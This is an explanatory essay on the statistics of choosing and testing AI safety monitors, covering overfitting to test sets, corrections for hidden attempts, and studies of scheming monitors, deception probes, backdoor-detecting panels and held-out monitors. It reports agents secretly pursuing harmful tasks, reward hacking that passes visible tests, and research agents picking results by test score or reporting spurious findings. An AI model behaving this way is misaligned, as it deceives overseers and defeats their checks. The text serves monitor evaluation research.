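1. Choose a threshold for disagreement between the two sets, and a budget for the number of disagreements to reveal.
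2. Score each new candidate on both sets and find the gap between the scores.
3. Compare the gap with the threshold after adding some random noise to the threshold.
4. If the gap is smaller, return the screening score. The team learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
5. If the gap is larger, return the test score with some random noise added, and take one off the budget.
6. When the budget reaches zero, stop using the test set.

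The noise comes from differential privacy, a set of techniques for publishing statistics so that no single record noticeably changes them. If no single transcript noticeably affects the answers, engineers can't fit a monitor to the quirks of single transcripts. Mania and colleagues note that, in the worst case, such methods can answer quadratically more questions than an ordinary test set. Ignoring constants, if an ordinary test set could answer 1,000 questions, these methods could answer a million.

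The company's sets are too small for this method to help much. With 100 harmful transcripts in one and 400 in the other, a candidate's two catch rates typically differ by 4.5 points through sampling error alone. At a threshold of 4 points, more than a third of candidates would use up some of the budget even without any overfitting. The added noise would also have to be much smaller than the few points separating the monitors.

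### Why old benchmarks have held up

If teams regularly came near the worst case, popular benchmarks would have become useless long ago. Researchers have tested thousands of image classifiers on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard collections of labeled pictures. Mania and colleagues cite a replication in which other researchers built new test sets using the original procedures. Accuracy was generally lower on the new sets, but the newer models still did better than the older ones, and adaptive overfitting seemed to have little or no effect.

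Mania and colleagues attribute this to similarity among the models. ImageNet models agree on far more images than their accuracy alone would imply, and so do the models that an automated search tries. If two monitors agree on 95% of the 400 transcripts, the difference between their scores has a standard error of only about 1.1 points, so adding the second monitor is unlikely to raise the top score much by luck. With the similarity that Mania and colleagues measured, the ImageNet test set could support about four times as many models at a given accuracy as the standard calculation allows.

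This is less reassuring for monitors. ImageNet has tens of thousands of test images, while a monitor's test set may have a few hundred harmful cases. Mania and colleagues also mention evidence that having many classes helps prevent overfitting, and a monitor usually has only two. Hu and Tang's prompt-rewriting experiments showed how badly a search can overfit a very small set.

Models can also be much less alike on the score that matters than they seem overall. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) trained five versions of a small Qwen model and tested them on 14,042 general knowledge questions and 1,319 math problems. With all the questions pooled, the typical correlation between two versions' results was 0.90. But the leaderboard score weights each benchmark equally, and its sampling errors had a correlation of only 0.46 between versions.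 The smaller math benchmark, on which the versions were much less alike, accounted for 91% of the score's variance.

The company's test set has a similar imbalance, with 4,000 harmless transcripts and 400 harmful ones. Two monitors could agree on almost all of the harmless transcripts and still catch quite different sabotage. The company should measure agreement on the harmful transcripts to judge how much the monitors' similarity protects it.

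### A correction for adaptive prompt search

Recent work has tried to correct for adaptive search directly. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, consider a program that searches for a better prompt within a fixed budget. They want to know how well the whole procedure would do on new cases, on average, if someone ran the search again and installed the result. Their method, SIREN, works as follows:

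1. Let the search finish, then freeze a shortlist of prompts.
2. Take a pool of cases that the search never used and split it at random into two halves.
3. Score the shortlist on the first half and turn the scores into weights, with more weight for better prompts.
4. Score the shortlist on the second half and take the weighted average.
5. Repeat with ten different splits and average the results.

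A version of the bootstrap then gives a confidence interval without rerunning the search. This version accounts for how each case affects both the weights and the final scores.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN on math and law questions with 11 language models, two search programs and four budgets. The top prompt's score on the evaluation pool was on average 1.0 to 3.1 points above their reference value, depending on the subject and search program. SIREN's average error was between −0.20 and 0.08 points.

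Most of this advantage comes from using the weighted shortlist's performance as the reference value. The weights in these experiments were nearly equal because they are proportional to e^score, with scores between 0 and 1, so a prompt that is 10 points better gets only about 11% more weight. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target on new data, the average absolute error was 0.22 points for the top score and 0.24 for SIREN. If the company applied the same weights to its four survivors, it would get about 79%, close to their plain average, but it needs an estimate for A, the monitor it will install.

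SIREN starts after an adaptive search, with a fixed shortlist and unused cases, so it doesn't undo the search's effects. Zhang and colleagues leave fully open-ended search to future work. Once the company has fresh cases, it can also use the simpler methods for a fixed list, such as RULER.

### How many hidden attempts would overturn a claim?

An outside evaluator who doesn't know how many monitors the company tried can still calculate the largest number for which a result would remain significant. With Bonferroni's correction, that number is 5% divided by the p-value, rounded down. A's p-value against the incumbent was 0.0027, so its result remains significant if the company tested at most 18 monitors on those transcripts. B's p-value was 0.022, so its limit is two. The company tested four, so A's result remains significant and B's does not.

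Yang and Chen use the correlation between the attempts to get a less cautious answer. If none of k hidden candidates is better than the comparison model, and their leads over it all have correlation r, the chance that the largest lead exceeds z standard errors is at most

∫ φ(g) × [1 − Φ((z − √r × g) / √(1 − r))^k] dg

where g is the luck that the leads share. For each value of g, the term in square brackets is the chance that at least one candidate has enough luck of its own to exceed z. The evaluator raises k until the result reaches 5%. With r = 0.5, A's claim would survive about 33 attempts.

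Nobody outside the company knows r either, so Yang and Chen plot the permitted number of attempts against the lowest correlation between any two hidden candidates. The average correlation isn't enough, because one unusual candidate in a family of near-copies adds another good chance of a high score by luck.

They applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models. Of 394 claims that a model was better than the one ranked just below it, 391 failed an ordinary test with no correction at all. The median lead was only 0.17 standard errors. Hidden attempts therefore mattered for very few claims. For five claims near the top of the leaderboard's two versions, Bonferroni's correction allows:

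| Claim | Lead, in standard errors | Attempts that the claim survives |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1, rank 3 | 1.81 | 1 |
| Version 2, rank 1 | 2.44 | 6 |
| Version 1, rank 1 | 2.61 | 11 |
| Version 2, rank 4 | 3.01 | 38 |
| Version 1, rank 2 | 3.26 | 89 |

Yang and Chen use 27 as a reference point, the number of Llama 4 variants that Meta privately tested on another leaderboard before one release. The top claim on version 1 would still hold after 27 attempts only if every pair of hidden variants had a correlation of at least 0.69. This minimum rises to 0.85 after allowing for errors in their other estimates. In the most uniform family they measured on this leaderboard, the least similar pair had a correlation of 0.79. These results don't show that the model's developer tried 27 variants.

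The calculation covers only candidates that the developer fixed before seeing benchmark results, though it works even if we don't know how the developer chose among them. An evaluator therefore needs to know how the developer made its candidates as well as how many it made.

### When an agent does the searching

Automated research agents make extra attempts easy, and a person may see only the final report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, examined how two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, choose which experiment to report. They gave each system five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test data. Then they reversed only the test results, so that the worst experiment on training and validation data had the best test score.

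In 200 trials under each condition, Agent Laboratory chose the worst experiment 1% of the time with the normal test scores and 10% with the reversed ones. For The AI Scientist v2, the share rose from 0% to 49%. A system that ignored test scores would have made the same choices in both conditions. Neither system trained on the test data, but the part of each system that rates experiments had access to the test results when it made the selection after training.

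Newer agents can find false results in other ways. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave four frontier coding agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for one compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result in 54% to 98% of runs, with Claude Opus 5.5 at 54% and GPT-6.1-Sol at 88%. Some agents corrected their p-values for multiple comparisons, but this didn't fix the problem, because they had also used the data to decide which comparisons to count.

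An agent has one advantage over a human analyst, which is that a researcher can reset it and run it again. Gunsilius and colleagues use this to correct the p-value:

1. Save the agent's original instructions and the code for the analysis it chose.
2. Draw many smaller random samples from the data, without repeating any case.
3. Run the saved code on each sample. Sort the samples by whether the p-value is at or below the original one.
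4. Run a fresh copy of the agent on some samples from each group, and record how often it chooses the same analysis.
5. Calculate the corrected p-value as p × a₁ / (p × a₁ + (1 − p) × a₀), where p is the original p-value and a₁ and a₀ are the shares of runs that chose the same analysis in the favorable group and the other group.

Suppose an agent reports p = 0.02 and chooses the same analysis in 60% of favorable samples but 24% of the others. The corrected p-value is 0.012 / (0.012 + 0.235), or about 0.049. If it chose the analysis equally often in both groups, the p-value would stay at 0.02. In simulations, the correction reduced the rate of false findings to about 5%.

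The method works only if the agent chooses the same analysis reasonably often and behaves much the same way on smaller samples. The person must also have written the instructions without looking at the data. An agent free to write any monitor prompt would rarely write the same one twice, so the company couldn't estimate a₁ and a₀. The company would do better to store the test labels where the agent can't read them, let the agent search on the other data, and have someone else run the final test.

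### Preregistration and candidate logs

Preregistration means writing down an analysis before seeing the data that will test it. Gunsilius and colleagues note that fully specifying the analysis in advance would remove the selection problem but would also make an agent much less useful. When choosing a monitor, the company can leave the search on the screening data unrestricted and preregister only the final test.

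The company should fix the finalists, the test and the correction in advance. It should also write down beforehand its rule for excluding transcripts, such as those with disputed labels, and what it will install if no finalist passes.

It should also log every run on the test set, including runs that crashed or that someone stopped early, and note whether each candidate's designers had already seen test results. The company's log would show that the engineers wrote E after reading A's errors. An evaluator would then know to treat E's 85% as provisional until the company tests E on fresh transcripts.

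Yang and Chen recommend that leaderboards ask for the same two things, a count of the candidates and a record of how the developer fixed the list before getting any benchmark results. They caution that a declared count doesn't prove the developer followed the procedure. Logs that a system writes automatically make claims easier to check. When Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect selection by test score, it was right 53.5% of the time with only the final paper, barely better than guessing, and 70% of the time with the logs and code as well. The share of real cases it caught rose from 32% to 67%, and its false positive rate hardly changed.

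### A case where reuse is safe

Suppose the company installs A and later trains an updated version, A2, on separate data. It wants to know whether A2 catches more sabotage than A, and it still has A's results on the 400 harmful transcripts. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, show that reusing those transcripts for the comparison can be safe, even though the company chose A partly for its score on them.

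The reason is the sign of the error. The company measures A2's gain by subtracting A's score from A2's:

measured gain = true gain + A2's sampling error − A's optimism

If A's score is a point too high, A2 starts the comparison a point behind. Because A2 is a version of A, it may also do well by luck on some of the same transcripts, but its score will usually be inflated by less than A's. In Chen and Li's main experiments, the selected model's score was 1.3 to 3.3 points too high on average, and reusing the data understated the gain from an update by 1.1 to 1.8 points.

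A low average doesn't guarantee few false claims, so they also proved a limit for the exact McNemar test. Suppose A2 is no better than A. When only one of them catches a transcript, the chance that it was A2 is at most 50%. Every transcript that A caught also helped A win the original contest, so learning that A won can only lower that chance. The test passes A2 when A2 catches enough of these transcripts, so the original selection can't raise the chance of a false pass above 5%. This holds however strongly the monitors' errors are correlated.

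The proof has four conditions:

- The transcripts are independent draws from the same population.
- The selection and the later test use the same right-or-wrong scoring.
- The company chose the top scorer, with a fixed rule for ties.
- The training data, method and random seed for the update don't depend on the reused transcripts.

The company also required A to beat the incumbent. The theorem doesn't include this requirement, but the same reasoning seems to apply, since the requirement also favored A on the transcripts A caught.

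Chen and Li measure the savings in model runs. Model A's results are already on file, so 256 new runs give 256 paired comparisons, instead of the 128 they would give if both models had to run on fresh cases. The company would gain more from not having to find another 400 harmful transcripts.

The researchers tested a procedure that reuses the old test cases and adds new ones if the budget allows. The updates were to language models that either sorted banking questions or produced inflected forms of words. Half the updates used a training recipe that should help, and half used one that should cause forgetting or overfitting.

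| | Helpful recipes accepted | Harmful recipes accepted | Runs saved by stopping early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking questions, reused cases | 22 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 96 of 256 |
| Banking questions, fresh cases only | 21 of 24 | 0 of 24 | 48 of 256 |
| Word forms, reused and fresh cases | 26 of 32 | 1 of 32 | 46 of 334 |
| Word forms, fresh cases only | 28 of 32 | 0 of 32 | 26 of 334 |

The one "harmful" update that the procedure accepted improved accuracy by 1.9 points on new data. The procedure saves runs by stopping as soon as the remaining results can't change the verdict, which doesn't affect the error rate.

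Reuse didn't make the final models significantly more accurate than a fresh test did. The helpful updates in these experiments were mostly large enough for either test to detect. In 112 earlier experiments where the update improved accuracy on new data, reuse accepted the update in 99 and the fresh test accepted it in 86. Reuse helps most when the fresh test would be too small, as long as the extra pairs make up for the understated gain.

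The guarantee covers only one update, so it doesn't limit the total number of false claims if the company updates its monitor every quarter and keeps testing on the same transcripts.

It also fails if the company uses the old transcripts to design or choose the update. Chen and Li give an example with 19 cases and two possible updates, neither better than the original. Each would pass 2.8% of the time if the team chose it in advance. If the team picks whichever scores higher on the reused cases, the chance of a false pass rises to 5.3%, above the 5% limit. E is a more serious case because the engineers wrote its new instruction after reading the transcripts that A missed. The company can test A2 on the 400 old transcripts, but it needs new ones to test E.

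## Selection in published studies of AI monitors

Published studies of real monitors differ in which cases the researchers used to pick the best-performing monitor and in whether they then scored it on those same cases.

### Prompts chosen on synthetic transcripts

Storf and colleagues wanted a monitor for scheming, in which an agent secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to do its job. Current models rarely scheme unprompted, so the researchers had language models write the selection data. In one method, STRIDE, a single model writes a whole transcript and revises it until a second model rates it as realistic. In the other, Gloom, one model plays the agent and another simulates its environment. Each method produced 1,000 transcripts, half of them containing scheming.

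To set that number, the researchers first scored typical monitors on growing subsets of transcripts. At about 1,000 transcripts, the ranking had settled and most of the prompts' confidence intervals no longer overlapped.

Six language models wrote two prompts each, and the researchers wrote three simple ones. The researchers ran all 15 prompts on three LLMs and picked the combination of prompt and LLM with the highest partial AUROC on each synthetic set. They tested the winners on 7,500 transcripts of agents working in real software sandboxes, where a program checked whether the agent had carried out a hidden harmful task. The winner on the Gloom data scored 0.853 and the winner on the STRIDE data scored 0.866.

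The search didn't inflate these two scores, because it didn't use the 7,500 transcripts. The researchers had also used synthetic data to compare scoring formats. With one LLM, the partial AUROC was about 0.27 when they asked for a yes or no and 0.905 when they asked for a score from 1 to 10.

They also checked whether the ranking of prompts carried over to the test set by running the worst, median and best prompts from each search, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the LLM. The order held for STRIDE. For Gloom, the best prompt did slightly worse than the median one, though their intervals overlapped. Searching on the Gloom data helped avoid a bad prompt but didn't clearly find one better than the median.

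More intensive optimization added little to the best prompt from the search. In human refinement, researchers studied a prompt's mistakes, wrote five versions of a fix and kept the one with the best validation score, for up to three rounds. They also tried two automatic prompt optimizers. These methods produced real gains on the test set when they started from a bare one-line prompt. When they started from the best prompt in the search, the score on synthetic data rose little, and the test score usually stayed flat or fell. Human refinement on the STRIDE data was the exception, with a statistically significant improvement. One significant result among several comparisons is weak evidence, and Storf and colleagues also treat it as isolated.

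The automatic optimizers couldn't use partial AUROC because they need a separate score for each transcript, so they minimized yes-or-no errors at a threshold of 5. A prompt tuned on one metric and judged on another can look overfitted when it isn't. But human refinement did use partial AUROC and mostly reached the same ceiling, so this mismatch probably isn't the main reason for the ceiling.

The pattern was the same in a smaller experiment with Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. The prompt search raised partial AUROC by 0.19 over an untuned prompt. Human refinement, automatic optimization and fine-tuning the model itself gave no significant further gain.

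### Overfitting or mismatch

A monitor chosen on synthetic transcripts can do worse on realistic ones for two reasons. It may have suited those particular 1,000 transcripts by luck, or synthetic transcripts may differ from realistic ones in general. A team can separate the two by also scoring the monitor on fresh synthetic transcripts:

total drop = (selection score − fresh synthetic score) + (fresh synthetic score − realistic score)

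The first part is optimism. The second is mismatch, which neither more synthetic transcripts nor a correction for multiple comparisons would reduce.

A simple search of this size inflates the winner's score only slightly. In the bell-curve model, a partial AUROC of 0.9 measured on 500 scheming and 500 harmless transcripts has a standard error of about 0.017. If 45 equally good monitors had errors with a correlation of 0.7, the top score would be about 0.02 too high. A much larger drop on realistic transcripts would suggest mismatch, or overfitting during later refinement.

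Storf and colleagues tested for mismatch by running another search on 1,000 sandbox transcripts kept out of the test set, followed by one round of human refinement. If mismatch were the main thing holding the monitors back, the resulting monitor should have beaten the two chosen on synthetic data. It scored 0.81 (95% interval 0.79 to 0.83), lower than both. The researchers conclude that mismatch doesn't fully explain the ceiling. However, the 1,000 transcripts came from only some of the five kinds of sandbox in the test set, so they may not have matched it well either.

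The sandbox transcripts also differ from real use. The agents pursued harmful tasks because the researchers had told them to. The researchers also excluded the 49% of hidden-task runs in which the agent didn't verifiably complete the task, because they couldn't tell whether it had tried and failed or ignored the task. The score of 0.866 therefore describes how well the monitor detects successful sabotage, and the monitor might do better or worse on failed attempts.

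### Choosing a probe's layer

Four studies from 2026 used different data to choose a probe's layer:

- Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used cross-validation on the training data.
- Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, used a separate validation split. Their probe detects agents whose final reports claim work that they didn't do.
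- Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, compared three layers on validation cases and then used one of them for all their main deception probes.
- Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, reports the best layer for each model and dataset, apparently picked by its score on the test cases.

| Study | Layer chosen | AUROC | Did the scored cases choose the layer? |
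|---|---|---|---|
| Bajwa and Poesio, deception | 12 | 0.722 | No |
| Xu and colleagues, Qwen3-14B | 23, 14 and 31 with three random seeds | 0.923 | No |
| Natarajan and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B | 20 | 0.721 | No |
| Aiersilan, linear probes | 13 to 32 | 0.904 to 1.000 | Apparently yes |

The AUROCs aren't comparable with each other, because the tasks differ so much.

Bajwa and Poesio avoided inflating their test scores by choosing the layer on training data, but many layers scored almost the same on that data. Every layer from 11 to 20 had a cross-validated AUROC of at least 0.996, and layers 12 and 13 both scored 1.000. They chose layer 12, the earlier of the two. On two other collections of deceptive conversations, the best of five probes at that layer scored only 0.722. Luck in choosing among 32 layers can't explain a drop that large.

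The results on the two collections instead suggest a mismatch between the training and test data. In one collection, as in the training data, the honest and deceptive examples contain the same answer and differ only in the instructions before it. The best probe scored 0.992 on that collection. In the other, the answers differ, and the best probe scored 0.706. A probe on another layer might have done better on the second collection, but there was no way to tell from the training data.

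In the *MCAIR* experiments, the chosen layer ranged from 14 to 31 depending on the random seed. We would expect this if many layers work about equally well, in which case picking the wrong one reduces performance only slightly. A single winning layer is therefore poor evidence about where a model represents dishonesty. The reported AUROC is an average over three seeds, so it describes the method better than it describes any one probe that a company might install.

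Xu and colleagues compared their probes with six versions of an LLM judge, made from two LLMs and three amounts of evidence. On average, the probe's AUROC was 0.086 higher than that of the best judge for each model. They picked the best judge by its test score, so the comparison favored the judges and, if anything, understates the probe's advantage.

To measure how much the layer matters, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on true statements, each preceded by an instruction to be either honest or deceptive. The probes differed in instruction wording, statements, layer and the tokens they read. Instruction wording explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC and the layer only 2.7%. On a larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, the shares were 71.0% and 5.8%. These shares depend on the options tried, which included dozens of instructions but only layers 20, 25 and 31 on the main model. Including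 very early layers would probably have raised the layer's share.

Choosing the layer on test data probably had little effect on Aiersilan's results. Each dataset had 400 items, 80 of them for testing. With 40 true and 40 false answers, an AUROC of 0.91 has a standard error of about 0.034. If the errors of 33 layers have a correlation of 0.9, the highest AUROC will be about 0.02 too high, and averaging over three seeds may reduce this. Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed layer for each model would lower AUROC by at most 0.02.

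The perfect scores have a more serious problem. They come from a dataset built from only 78 simple facts, such as the capitals of countries. A set of 400 items must use each fact about five times on average, so a random split almost certainly puts the same facts in both the training and test data. Choosing the layer on separate cases wouldn't fix this unless those cases also used different facts.

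### Pairs and panels of monitors

A team can also combine monitors, for example by averaging their scores. This adds many candidates, since 24 monitors make 276 pairs and 2,024 triples.

Jha (2026), in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*, tested 24 open-weight models as monitors for hidden backdoors in code, using 172 backdoored programs and 1,203 honest ones. The metric was partial AUROC for false positive rates up to 10%, on which random scoring gets 0.05. The best single monitor scored 0.803 and the best pair 0.808.

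Both figures come from searching the test data for the top scorer, and Jha treats the 0.005 difference as selection noise. In the bell-curve model, each score has a standard error of about 0.03, six times the difference. The search over pairs also had more than ten times as many chances to produce a lucky score.

Jha then chose panels on one set of data and tested them on another, with 767 backdoors written by six AI models and 600 honest programs. The selection rule was

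panel score = members' skill − w × their agreement

where w is the weight on diversity. At w = 0, the rule considers only skill. The selected triples scored as follows on the new data:

| Weight on diversity, w | Partial AUROC of the selected triple |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.723 |
| 4 | 0.440 |
| Diversity only | 0.068 |

The single monitor with the best validation score reached 0.733. Its lead of 0.010 over the best triple is too small to show that one monitor is better than three, but the results give no reason to use three.

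How useful a panel seems also depends on what it is compared with. In an earlier study by Koran and colleagues, whose data Jha reused, nearly 95% of diverse panels of five monitors beat a single call to a stronger model at about the same cost. Jha also ran six prompts on one model, Qwen3-8B. The best panel of these prompts scored 0.226, which is 52% better than the baseline prompt (0.149) but slightly worse than the best single prompt (0.228). A company deciding whether to pay for a panel should compare it with the best single monitor it could have chosen. If it uses the test data to pick that monitor, the winner's curse will make the panel look slightly worse than it is.

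Diversity was a poor guide because monitors can agree for two reasons. Jha models the score of monitor m on backdoored program i as

score = a_m × d(i) + e_m(i)

where d(i) is how easy the backdoor is to detect, a_m is how closely the monitor's scores follow that, and e_m(i) is the monitor's own error. Two monitors can agree because they both notice the obvious backdoors or because they make the same mistakes. Across the 276 pairs, the first kind of agreement had a rank correlation of −0.25 with the gain from combining the monitors, and the second had one of +0.26. The two nearly canceled out, so total agreement had a correlation of only 0.05 with the gain.

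Weak monitors looked diverse mostly because they were wrong about different programs. Their scores had an average correlation of about 0.18, compared with 0.58 for competent monitors from different model families. Because good monitors' scores are more correlated, choosing among them should inflate the top score less than choosing among poor monitors with the same standard error.

Jha also asked whether monitors from the same model family agree more than monitors from different families. With 22 monitors, the average correlation was 0.104 higher within families than between them (p = 0.037). Jha then added two monitors because their families had only weak members, and chose them before their scores were known. The difference fell to 0.064 and the p-value rose to 0.18. Agreement within families barely changed, but agreement between families rose because one of the new monitors was fairly good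 and so agreed with the good monitors in other families. The original p-value would have failed a Bonferroni correction for just two tests.

The 276 pairs of monitors aren't independent, because each monitor is in 23 of them. Several versions of one sabotage scenario aren't independent either. An earlier version of the analysis resampled pairs and found that replacing a panel member with one from another family lowered detection by 0.008, a statistically significant difference. When Jha instead shuffled the family labels among the monitors, the p-value was 0.13.

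### The best detector for each case

Some studies estimate the potential of a group of detectors by calculating how well an oracle would perform. An oracle is an imaginary selector that always uses whichever detector turns out to be best for a particular case or dataset. The oracle gap is its lead over the best single detector. Real systems have to use a router, a program that picks a detector before anyone knows which one is right.

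Natarajan and colleagues made 16 probes for different types of deception, such as bluffing, evasion and concealment. Over ten datasets, the average AUROCs were:

| Probe | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Default probe | 0.689 |
| One probe, chosen on 150 validation cases | 0.721 |
| Best deception-type probe for each dataset, chosen afterward | 0.797 |

Part of the last figure is luck. If 16 equally good probes had errors with a correlation of 0.7, picking the best one on a dataset with 100 honest and 100 deceptive cases would raise a measured AUROC of 0.75 by about 0.03. One unusual dataset also accounts for 30% of the gain over the default probe. On that dataset, the default probe scored 0.374, which is worse than guessing, and the best probe scored 0.697.

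The researchers checked their choices by repeatedly splitting each dataset in half. In 45% of splits, the probe that did best on one half also did best on the other, compared with about 6% by chance. So some probes do suit some datasets, but the gain of 0.108 is probably too high. The average AUROC on the second halves would be a fairer estimate.

They also ran a test in which they chose the probe in advance to match the type of deception. The matching probe beat the default on 12 of 16 synthetic datasets, one for each type. It was among the top three probes on eight, compared with about three expected by chance. A company could use this result if it knew which type of deception to expect.

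Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, measured how large a gap luck alone can produce between the best single model and an oracle that picks the best model for each problem. They studied models that solve visual geometry problems, not monitors. They trained five copies of one model, changing only the random seed, and each copy tried 240 problems 16 times each. A copy covered a problem if it got at least 10% of its attempts right. The oracle covered 11.3 percentage points more of the problems than the best single copy.

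They then removed any real differences between the copies by pooling all 80 results for each problem and randomly dividing them into five groups of 16. The average oracle gap was still 9.6 points. When they picked the best copy for each problem using eight attempts and scored it on the other eight, the gap was only 2.0 points. Three routers that read the problem text changed coverage by −0.8 to +1.7 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

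The shuffling test can miss small effects. In simulations with a true gap of about 5 points, it found a significant difference only half the time. It did detect real specialists when Cakiroglu and colleagues trained models longer on different datasets, with an oracle gap of 5.4 points compared with 3.2 after shuffling. Even so, no router produced a gain at the 10% threshold. A few gains appeared at much higher thresholds, but only one of 36 intervals was entirely above zero.

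The bias can also go the other way. Shihab, Al Ahsan and Swaqeeb (2026), in *Opportunity Is Not Realizability*, gave eight language models the same questions and recorded one answer from each. Their oracle is right whenever at least one model is right. For a fixed set of answers, the oracle's score is a simple average with no winner to select, so it is unbiased. The score of the best single model is the highest of eight, so it tends to be too high. The measured gap between the two is therefore slightly too small on average.

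The gaps ranged from 9.7 to 30.7 points on four benchmarks. Shihab and colleagues picked the best of eight models on the same questions they used to measure the gaps, so they widened their intervals with a Bonferroni correction for all eight. The interval for the smallest gap grew from 6.6–13.6 points to 1.6–18.1. All four intervals stayed above zero, so the gaps were real, but the best router recovered only 7.5% to 14.4% of them.

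A real gap can be useless because there may be no way to tell from the case which model will be right. If eight models guessed independently on a question with four options, at least one would be right 90% of the time, but a router could pick a correct model only by chance.

The same goes for the company's monitors. Monitor A caught 81.5% of the harmful test transcripts, and A and the incumbent together caught 86%. The company could get all of those catches by flagging a transcript whenever either monitor does, but that would also combine their false alarms, raising the false positive rate from 1.05% to 1.5%. In the bell-curve model, loosening A's threshold to the same false positive rate would raise its catch rate to about 85%, so most of the apparent benefit of the second monitor is available without running it.

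### Monitors kept out of training

Developers sometimes train an AI model on one monitor's scores and keep other monitors out of training so that they can check the result independently. These other monitors resemble a held-out test set, but their accuracy can still change because training changes the outputs they judge.

Researchers tested this by training Qwen3-8B on programming tasks where it could earn reward by writing code that passed the visible test without solving the problem. In most runs, they subtracted a penalty from the reward based on one monitor's suspicion score for the output. They tracked how well each of four prompted monitors and two probes separated cheating from honest solutions. The probes read the outputs through a frozen copy of the original model, so any decline in their performance came from changes in the text, not in the trained model's activations.

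Most monitors got slightly worse even when no monitor affected the reward, probably because the outputs had changed. Using a probe in training made all the prompted monitors worse on average, and using a weak prompted monitor made the probes worse. Using the strongest prompted monitors made most of the others better.

In one run that used a weak monitor in training, the AUROC of a much stronger monitor not used in training fell from 0.996 to 0.810. The stronger monitor still scored the cheating as suspicious, but it had also begun to score honest code as suspicious, so resetting its threshold couldn't restore the lost accuracy. In other cases, a monitor gave cheating lower scores than before but could still separate it from honest work, so a new threshold would have helped.

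These results come from one small model and one kind of task, and many of the estimates have wide error bars. They still show that a monitor's score from before training may not hold afterward, even if the developers never trained the model on that monitor. Developers can catch a decline earlier by running the held-out monitor several times during training. But if they use those results to decide which version of the model to keep, the monitor no longer provides an independent check.
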